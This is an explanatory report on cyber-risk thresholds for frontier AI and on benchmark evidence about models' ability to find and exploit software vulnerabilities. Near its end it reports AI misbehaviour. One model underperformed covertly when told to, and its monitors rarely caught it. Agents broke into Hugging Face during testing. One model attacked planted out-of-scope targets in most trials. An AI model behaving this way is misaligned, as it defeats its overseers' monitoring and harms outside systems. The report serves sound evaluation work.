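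The size of an attack is also different from expected damage. In Halstead and Righetti's risk model, crossing their bar would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage, assuming developers release the AI models openly and without safeguards. The same increase could come from a higher chance of a $10 billion worm or a smaller rise in the chance of a $100 billion one, but only the larger attack would come close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An estimate of $1 billion a year therefore can't be compared directly with the $1 billion in California's law.

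### The industry's consensus and its critics

The Frontier Model Forum identifies two thresholds on which its members broadly agree: AI that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that can complete an attack without human intervention. The Forum notes that nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign. Most companies use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and indicate risk better than training compute does.

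The agreement on helping non-experts looks weaker in the companies' own wording. Microsoft refers to low-skilled attackers and Amazon to moderately skilled ones, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't specify an attacker in any of their levels. The Forum also says that frameworks generally neglect highly skilled attackers, yet a model can reach Microsoft's Critical level by helping "a well-resourced and expert actor". The Forum is describing its own members, and its report may make their positions look more alike than they are.

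It acknowledges that companies have no shared definition of "significant" uplift or "state of the art" security. They also haven't settled whether to worry more about a small increase in ability across many novices or a large increase for one attacker.

Jackson and colleagues are more critical, arguing that many thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. Words such as "meaningful" let developers shift what counts as crossing the threshold as models improve. Many frameworks also don't specify what a model should be compared with. A company could therefore approve every new model because each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total risk grows. OpenAI's framework partly avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for which risks count as new.

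Some companies have used numerical thresholds. One threshold in Magic's policy is a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework proposed a High rating for a model that more than doubled an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that test, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

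They also object to strict cut-offs, which classify a model as either safe or dangerous. They propose using a Bayesian network instead, a diagram of uncertain factors in which the links represent how each factor changes the probability of others. Analysts can include test results, expert opinion and reports of real attacks, and update the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

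(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

If the yearly chance of a major attack is 30% with the ability and 10% without it, passing the test raises the estimated chance from 14% to about 19%, while failing would lower it to about 11%. Analysts could then add factors such as safeguards or the number of willing attackers.

This approach makes uncertainty visible and prevents a weak test from deciding the outcome by itself. But someone still has to decide whether 19% is too high, so the cut-off now applies to the level of risk instead of the test score. The network also needs many probabilities for which there is little data. Partly for this reason, Halstead and Righetti limited their risk model to three terms. They cite evidence that simple forecasting models usually do as well as complex ones or better, especially when data is sparse, and warn that extra parameters give researchers more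 choices that outsiders can't easily check. This is a strong argument for starting with a small model for worms, since the relevant history consists largely of two attacks in 2017.

### What GovAI's bar gains and loses

GovAI names a share of people and a time limit, which avoids the vague wording that Jackson and colleagues criticise. Two assessors who accepted the same study could easily disagree about whether the help was "material", but they would have little room to disagree about whether 30% of the hackers had succeeded within three months.

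Unlike a benchmark score, the share can also be converted into a number of people, which makes harm easier to estimate. If there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers, as the survey respondents thought, a quarter of them is 2,500 to 25,000 people. But 25% may be a high bar, since even 1% would be 100 to 1,000 people, and one of them could be enough to release a worm. The figure is also as strict a cut-off as any that Jackson and colleagues object to, even though a result of 24% should worry a developer almost as much.

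Because GovAI's bar is so precise, it covers only one route to harm. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Jackson and colleagues describe both cases without mentioning anything like an elite exploit. They worry that thresholds built around rare and extreme attacks will miss AI's effect on common ones, and GovAI's bar would do little to fix that. Meta's fraud outcome covers some of these common attacks.

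A developer could keep a broad threshold and treat meeting GovAI's threshold as one way of crossing it. Amazon, for example, could specify that a model provides "material uplift" if it enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits within three months, while still allowing other evidence to count.

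## Why can finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits improve at different rates?

Nearly every large developer treats the ability to find zero-days as a warning sign, but GovAI's threshold is met only if hackers can also turn what they find into elite exploits. In 2025 and early 2026, AI models became good at finding vulnerabilities well before they became good at exploiting them, so a developer that tested only for discovery could have badly misjudged the risk.

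### A search and a sequence

Finding a vulnerability is mostly a search. Many copies of a model can look in different places at once, and only one has to succeed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and ask the model to find a vulnerability. Each copy focuses on a different file, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw, which had been in the code for 27 years, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

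Anyone who can make many attempts at finding a flaw has an advantage. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw, and 500 have more than a 99% chance.

Many flaws are also easy to confirm. When a program mishandles its memory, standard tools can detect the error as it happens, so researchers can check the model's findings independently. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 reports of bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and Carlini and colleagues say every one was real. But a crash proves only that there is a bug, and the 112 reports yielded 22 recognised vulnerabilities. Some flaws, such as a mistake that lets someone log in without a password, don't cause a crash because the program still appears to run normally. Automated tools have always struggled to find such mistakes.

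An exploit is more like a sequence of steps. One flaw may only let the attacker read memory that should be off limits, so the attacker has to chain it with others and keep the program in a predictable state throughout. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an exploit from a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger a flaw but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. For example, an attacker would have had to chain the Firefox flaws with others to use them, as Mozilla's Grinstead explained in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

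Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken mitigations that mainly make an attacker's work tedious, because a model can complete tedious steps quickly. They think mitigations that impose a hard barrier will remain useful.

Their results with Claude Mythos Preview, which they tested after Opus 4.6, show how much this matters. In FreeBSD, an operating system used on some servers, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave full remote control of a server, with no human help after the first request. The mitigations that would normally have blocked such an attack did not cover that part of the code. The model also found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. It did better at local privilege escalation, and in nearly a dozen cases it chained two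 to four flaws to get full control.

### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Suppose an exploit chain has four steps, and a model completes each with probability 0.5. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole chain with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

At a success rate of 0.9 per step, the model completes the whole task 66% of the time. Its success rate has less than doubled on each step but has risen more than tenfold on the whole task. The effect is stronger for longer chains.

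| Chance of completing each step | Four-step chain | Ten-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | Less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |

A model could therefore improve steadily for years while its score on long exploit chains stayed near zero, and then appear to acquire the skill suddenly. Its score on finding vulnerabilities would rise much earlier, because a search can succeed even if most attempts fail.

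Real steps are not independent, because some targets are easier than others, so assuming independence can make estimates of success too low or too high. Suppose half of all targets are so easy that the model completes every step, and the other half are so hard that it completes none. Its average success per step is still 50%, but it finishes the chain half the time instead of 6% of the time. Repeated attempts would not help, because the hard targets stay impossible. If the steps were independent, 50 attempts at a 6% chance would succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

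A failed step also doesn't have to end the attempt. If the model can recognise the failure and try each step up to three times, a 50% chance per try becomes 87.5% per step, and the chance of completing the chain rises from 6% to 59%. A model could therefore complete many more chains just by getting better at noticing its own mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, listed poor recovery from errors among the main weaknesses of late-2025 models in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. But Irregular was describing intrusions into whole networks, and recovery may be easier when the model is working on a single program that it can restart.

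Dependence between steps can also make a chain harder, because an early choice may rule out something a later step needs. A model that handles each step well in isolation can therefore still fail at the whole chain. The calculation is a reasonable guide to why scores might jump, but not a sound basis for predicting a particular model's score.

### The record up to April 2026

Halstead and Righetti write that when they ran their survey, between July 2025 and January 2026, frontier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities but weak at writing exploits. In June 2025, an AI system from the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that rewards people for reporting flaws, and by August it led the global ranking. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious zero-days in open-source software. The model found 22 vulnerabilities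 in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found. To succeed, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker might. The company ran the test several hundred times at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

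A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported results for Mythos Preview on the same test. The model wrote working exploits 181 times. In another 29 attempts, it gained control of some of the values the processor was using, which is progress towards an exploit but falls short of running the attacker's code.

*Firefox 147*, a page from an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, describes the test as 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash, with half marks for partial progress. The percentages match the counts of 2 and 181.

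| Model | Partial or full success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | About 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |

Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in two trials and made partial progress in about 36 others, so it was closer to exploiting the flaws than the headline comparison suggests. When partial successes count, the improvement is still about fivefold, compared with ninetyfold for full successes alone.

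Many of the 181 successes also used the same bugs. Mythos Preview relied on four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 on one, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the summary. A model that had worked out how to use one good bug could succeed with it repeatedly. When the testers removed the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview still had an overall success rate of 85.2%. That figure appears to include partial successes, so it doesn't show how many full exploits depended on those two bugs.

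The tests also left out the sandbox and several other defences that protect a real browser. The target imitated only the part of Firefox that handles web pages, so an attacker would have needed at least a sandbox escape as well to compromise a real browser. Carlini and colleagues say they built longer browser chains with Mythos Preview, including one that went from a web page to the operating system's core, but researchers worked with the model on the later stages. That chain also required the victim to visit a page, so it would not be an elite exploit.

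CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks, gives a rough measure of how much discovery improved between the two models. It checks whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and the score rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3* of the same summary. A score of 0.67 can't rise very far, so comparing this increase with the one in exploitation is somewhat unfair. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no upper limit. The odds of success on CyberGym rose by a factor of about 2.4, while the odds of full success on the Firefox test rose by a factor of more than 300. Reproducing a flaw that someone has already described is easier than finding a new one, so CyberGym is only a partial measure of discovery.

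Another of Anthropic's tests measures both skills on the same software. Each model runs once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and is graded on the worst crash it can cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, which is perhaps two to four times as many, depending on how one reads the older models' counts. It also caused a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, where the older models had none. This is the better comparison of the two because the targets are identical, although ten successes out of 7,000 is still a very low rate.

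The chain calculation can explain only part of the Firefox jump. If an exploit takes four independent steps, raising the overall success rate from 0.8% to 72.4% would require the chance of completing each step to rise from 30% to 92%, which is already a large improvement. With ten steps, it would have to rise from 62% to 97%. Nobody has published a count of the steps, so it isn't clear how much of the jump comes from multiplying across steps and how much from the model being much better at each one.

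Nearly all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which built the models and designed the Firefox test. Irregular's results are useful partly because they come from a different organisation. Its experts write tasks at three levels of difficulty and keep them private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Over about 18 months, success on the easy and medium tasks rose steadily. On the hard tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and then reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular says the hard tasks require chaining several vulnerabilities, and this is the pattern one would expect from tasks with longer chains.

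Each point in the series is an average over the best models of the time. Irregular also changed the tools it gave the models, so better tools could account for some of the rise. It assigns difficulty with a scoring system that its *Introducing SOLVE* describes as a framework for judgement, not an objective score.

The hard tasks require both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so their scores give limited evidence about the gap between the two skills. A score near zero could mean that models failed to find the flaws, or that they found them but couldn't exploit them. A score of 60% is more informative because a model has to do both to complete a task. That score also seems to conflict with the view that models of late 2025 were poor at writing exploits. The most likely explanation is that Irregular's tasks, although hard, were self-contained puzzles and less well defended than Firefox.

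### Does general coding ability drive both?

Many researchers would expect any gap between the two skills to close quickly. Carlini and colleagues see writing exploits as a mostly mechanical process of combining well-understood techniques. They say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and they attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made it better at fixing flaws. If they are right, a developer can't prevent a model from learning to write exploits by leaving the skill out of its training.

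The security researcher Heelan goes further in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), arguing that exploit development is itself well suited to search. Attackers can set up their own copy of the target, let the model try as many approaches as the budget allows, and check automatically whether each exploit works. Failed attempts on the copy alert nobody, whereas a single mistake inside someone else's network can expose the intruder and end the attack.

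Heelan tested this in January 2026 with two models older than Opus 4.6. He gave Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and turned on various modern mitigations. Across six scenarios, the models wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two, mostly in under an hour and for about $30 or less per attempt. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost roughly $50, or $150 including the attempts that ran in parallel. Spending more was still producing solutions when Heelan's budget ran out.

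This is good evidence against treating discovery as search and exploitation as something different. With enough attempts and a reliable check, a low chance of success per attempt may be enough for exploits too. But Heelan points out that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. His exploits also used known gaps in the mitigations rather than new ways to defeat them, although he adds that human exploit writers usually do the same. A month later, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on Firefox, so more attempts did not make up for a harder target.

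The gap therefore seems to depend on the target. Models had largely closed it for a small program by January 2026 and for part of a browser without its sandbox by April, but Mythos Preview still had not closed it for remote attacks on the Linux kernel. Estimates of how long the gap lasted depend just as much on when one starts counting. In 2024, well over a year before Mythos Preview, Google reported what it believed was the first case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. If one counts from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 found many zero-days, the gap lasted about two months.

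In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that the gap between finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits was unlikely to last very long, and it announced Mythos Preview the following month. So the view that one general ability drives both skills has done well as a forecast. It also fits the chain calculation, because the same steady improvement in coding would raise discovery scores first and exploit scores later.

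Models can still differ widely at any one time. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on the Firefox test and on almost every other cyber test in Anthropic's system card for the newer model. That might be because Mythos 5.1 is stronger in general, so the result is weak evidence about whether exploit writing is a separate skill. But a developer can't assume that two of its recent models are about equally good at writing exploits.

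### Discovery scores as a warning sign

A developer could wrongly infer from a high discovery score that a model has reached Elite Exploit Uplift. Opus 4.6 found hundreds of serious flaws in real software, yet it almost never produced a working exploit for Firefox, even with the sandbox removed. Restricting the model because of its discovery record would have kept a useful tool from people trying to fix their software. Anthropic thought at the time that the gap between the model's discovery and exploitation abilities gave defenders the advantage.

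A modest discovery score can also understate a model's ability to write exploits. The rise on CyberGym from 0.67 to 0.83 would have been a poor guide to how much better Mythos Preview was at exploitation. A model may also be much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and an attacker can get flaws from other sources, such as published patches. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos Preview produced proof-of-concept exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the Windows kernel, the first of them within 31 minutes of the patch. Even hackers who have to find their own flaws, as GovAI's bar requires, could search with one model or a conventional tool and write the exploit with a different model.

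Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym avoid this problem by supplying the flaw and testing exploitation directly. But it is hard to tell from a low score on a long chain how far a model is from succeeding. If the chain has four independent steps, a model that completes each step 10% of the time and one that completes each step 20% of the time would both probably score zero in 250 trials. A model at 30% would be expected to succeed twice, as Opus 4.6 did. Partial marks are more useful because they can rise while full success is still rare. A developer who saw partial or full success rise from 4.4% for Sonnet 4.6 to 15.2% for Opus 4.6 would have had some reason to expect more full exploits from the next model, even though the rate of full exploits was still below 1%.

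GovAI's threshold also concerns people working with a model, who may be able to help where the model is weakest. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of completing each of the first three steps in a chain, but only a 0.1 probability of completing the fourth. Working alone, it succeeds about 7% of the time. If a moderately skilled hacker can raise the probability for the fourth step to 0.9, the pair succeeds about 66% of the time, even though the model's discovery and exploit scores haven't changed.

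## What do automated exploit tests show about current models?

An automated exploit test usually gives a model a known flaw, a copy of the vulnerable software and some tools, and leaves it to work alone. A program then checks how far the model got. The strongest models of 2026 did very well, but none of the main tests requires all four features of an elite exploit at once, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can write one.

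### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) turns 898 real vulnerabilities into tasks. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 193 are in the Linux kernel, and 185 are in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and several other browsers. Academic researchers designed the test, with some help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

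The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn these into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. As proof, it must retrieve a secret string, which the test generates afresh and stores where only such code can reach it. The model gets no credit for partial progress. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the exploit relied on a different flaw.

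In the main experiment, each model had one two-hour attempt at each task, with standard mitigations switched off. The researchers then switched the mitigations on and reran the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Tasks solved, mitigations off | Of those, solved again with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
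| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off and 15 times as many with them on. The wider gap would be expected if mitigations add steps to the chain. Still, its 45 successes with mitigations on were only 5% of all the tasks.

GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one. Wang and colleagues treat kernel exploits as an especially strong sign of ability, partly because other programs constantly disturb the kernel's memory and a crash gives the model little information about what went wrong.

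The two-hour limit held some models back more than others. With six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after the second hour. Together, the models solved 239 of the tasks across all the runs. Nobody knows how many of the tasks are solvable in total, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

Later scores are higher but hard to compare. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The ordinary model had solved 13% of the tasks in the original paper. OpenAI's version of the test has 869 tasks, and OpenAI used both two-hour and six-hour limits for GPT-5.6 Sol, so much of the difference probably comes from the set-up. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI removed the time limit and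 capped how much text the model could produce. Astra beat Sol under those conditions, especially when both had to keep their solutions short.

### ExploitBench

ExploitGym gives a score of zero both to a model that can't trigger a flaw and to one that fails at the last step. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test built at Carnegie Mellon University, records the stages in between. It uses 41 flaws in V8, all reported since 2024, and leaves on all the engine's normal mitigations, including V8's own sandbox, which is designed to confine damage to a limited area of the engine's memory.

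The model receives the patch, which shows where the flaw is, but no input that triggers it. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose turns over hours so that slow servers at a model's provider would not lower its score. The grading program checks for 16 abilities in five tiers. It tests the more advanced ones with new random values each time, and an exploit must work in all three rounds.

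The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in the best of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | Got past that sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
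| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In May 2026, most of the best public models could misuse the engine's memory but could not escape its sandbox. A pass-or-fail test would have given all of them zero and hidden the difference between Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a paper on drawing out agents' ability in long exploitation tasks, separately reports the share of runs that escape the sandbox, because several models stall there.

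Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 each on average. Three attempts at all 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who does the same against the deployed version of V8. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the model's transcripts and compared the model to a "fairly competent browser / JS engine security researcher", according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. In one case, the model made a technique work that Lee and a colleague had dismissed as too complex.

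OpenAI described the newer model Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Astra then scored 100% in September, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code, so Astra's score of 100% means that it did this at least once for each of the 41 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plots the average over all attempts. Suppose a model shows all 16 abilities in one attempt and only 4 of them in each of the other four attempts. It scores 100% by OpenAI's method and 40% by Epoch AI's. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a hacker who needs only one working exploit, but the average is a better guide to how long the hacker might have to wait for it.

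Astra may also have used answers from its training data on some tasks. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw that the testers had supplied, but got its own code to run by exploiting a different V8 flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that such recall may have inflated the result. ExploitBench gave the attempt full marks, though ExploitGym's judge would have rejected it.

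To check, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still ran its own code far more often than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. This is much better evidence than the perfect score because memory can't explain success with flaws that nobody had published. Astra may still have learned general techniques from older exploits, as human researchers do.

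### Tests against hardened software

In OpenAI's most demanding tests, the model has to find flaws itself. For Sol, the company used an internal evaluation called VulnLMP, in which the model searches widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for flaws and tries to exploit them. It can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. Testers treated a crash as only a lead and wanted proof that the model could do something harmful with it.

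Sol found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program. In one case, it got further with a memory flaw that GPT-5.5 had only turned into a crash. But it never produced a complete exploit chain. OpenAI attributed this more to poor judgement than to limited breadth of search, as Sol had trouble choosing which leads to pursue and turning crashes into something useful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar weakness, with performance falling on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period. OpenAI rated Sol as High and cited the VulnLMP result as evidence against a Critical rating.

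Astra succeeded where Sol had failed. In new tests, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

One target was a browser, where Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and build an exploit chain that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build they had tested lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was a hardened operating system, where Astra found several more flaws and, within 12 hours, wrote an exploit that took it from an ordinary account to full control of the machine.

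Astra also did much better than Sol on Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets similar to software that OpenAI uses internally. It broke into ten of them and Sol broke into one. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days.

OpenAI concluded from these results and the automated tests that Astra was Critical, a rating its framework defines partly as the ability to write zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human intervention. The rating seems reasonable, but the expert tests that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system, so the claim that Astra can do this for many systems depends on a judgement that it would do as well on others. OpenAI also withheld the names of the products while their makers worked on fixes, so outsiders could not check the results.

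Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some independent evidence. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current commercial products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the test's 226 tasks, and Sol solved 34. The difficulty labels are not very informative, since Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks but only 30% of the medium ones. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks, which Irregular labels "Elite", a term unrelated to GovAI's definition.

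Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly, or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power. If the second explanation is right, Irregular's result mainly shows what Astra can do with less time and computing power.

### How the results compare with an elite exploit

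The table compares the best outcome in each test with GovAI's four features. "Not tested" means the feature was not part of the task.

| Test | Zero-click | Remote code execution | Administrator privileges or higher | More than 10 million systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, ordinary programs | Not tested | Yes, on a test server | No | Varies, and the flaws have patches |
| ExploitGym, V8 | No, a victim would have to visit a page | Only in the engine by itself | No | Yes for the software, but the flaws have patches |
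| ExploitGym, Linux kernel | Not tested | No, the model starts on the machine | Yes | Unclear, and many of the flaws have patches |
| ExploitBench | No, a victim would have to visit a page | Only in the engine by itself | No | Yes for the software, but the flaws have patches |
| OpenAI, browser | No, the browser had to open a file | Yes | Not shown | Probably |
| OpenAI, operating system | Not tested | No, the model starts on the machine | Yes | Probably |
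| Irregular, database server | Apparently | Yes | No, only those of the database program | Not shown |

ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs are further from the threshold than they may seem. Reading the secret string requires administrator rights, but the testers put a small helper program on the machine and gave it those rights in advance. A model that runs the helper has shown that it can execute code, but not that it has gained control of the machine.

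After a successful V8 exploit, an attacker has even more left to do. V8 has its own sandbox, and a real browser runs V8 inside another. An attacker who escaped both would still have only the browser user's privileges on most machines, and would need someone to visit the page.

An attacker could in principle combine Astra's two exploits against hardened targets. If the browser ran on that operating system, the browser exploit would get from a web page onto the machine, and the operating system exploit would take full control of it. The combination would have three of the four features. It would not be zero-click, because OpenAI says the browser chain worked when the browser opened an HTML file.

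In Irregular's database case, Astra found a memory flaw in a widely deployed open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server, including on the latest version. An attacker would need only network access, because the server accepts connections without any action by a user. But the exploit gained only the privileges of the database program, and many database servers do not accept connections from the open internet. Combined with a local privilege escalation, an exploit like this could meet three of the four features, and the fourth would depend on how many servers an attacker could reach.

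The choice of targets is another limit, since most of the plausible elite exploits in GovAI's count attacked phones or messaging apps. ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, and ExploitBench covers only V8. FrontierCyber includes phones, and Astra found a flaw in one phone that let an app change or delete text messages without permission, though the attacker would first have to get that app onto the phone.

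Most of these tests also supply source code, which vendors of closed software keep secret. Its absence may not be a large obstacle. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts, while Sol solved 68.7%. But understanding a program is only the first step in finding and exploiting a flaw in it.

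### What makes a model look weaker or stronger than it is

A low score can result from poor elicitation, and no single set-up produced the best results for every model. Lee and Brumley sent models automatic reminders when they seemed stuck or were about to give up. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the engine for 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its attempts ended in technical failures, and Mythos Preview's count of full exploits fell slightly, from 18 to 16. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own coding tool, it completed one exploit it had not managed before, and its average cost per attempt was $10 instead of $51.

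Opus 4.7 illustrates how much persistence matters. It solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, but it spent an average of only 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable, Wang and colleagues found, but a hacker could tell it to keep trying.

Models might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on two tests of other abilities and hide it, the company's monitors rarely caught this by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. This is a reason for caution about any low score, but it isn't evidence that Astra held back on its cyber tests, where it scored very high.

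Refusals can reduce a score to almost nothing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted security researchers, completed 95% of requests involving exploit chains and similar work, while the standard model with its safeguards completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model had used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit.

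Testers who want to measure ability switch off the filters, but a model may still refuse because of its training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks. Refusals also make it hard to interpret GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead over Sol on that test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to write better exploit chains and to refuse less. Either change could have raised its score.

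Cheating is harder to classify. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string 226 times and GPT-5.5 did so 210 times, but the judge accepted only 157 and 120 of these, respectively, as using the intended flaw. In most of the rejected cases, the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. A hacker wouldn't care which flaw an exploit used, so the raw counts may be the better measure for GovAI's threshold. On those counts, the two models were almost level. Some of the successes could still reflect memories of old, patched flaws.

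The judge can also make mistakes. On a sample of 58 attempts labelled by experts, one AI judge agreed with the experts every time. The other, Opus 4.6, wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. Only Opus 4.6 scored Mythos Preview. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrongly counted, which is too few to change the ranking.

Attacking the test itself is a more serious kind of cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running ExploitGym. The current version of the test runs entirely offline. OpenAI later added tempting targets to the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so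 its results are less likely to come from this sort of shortcut.

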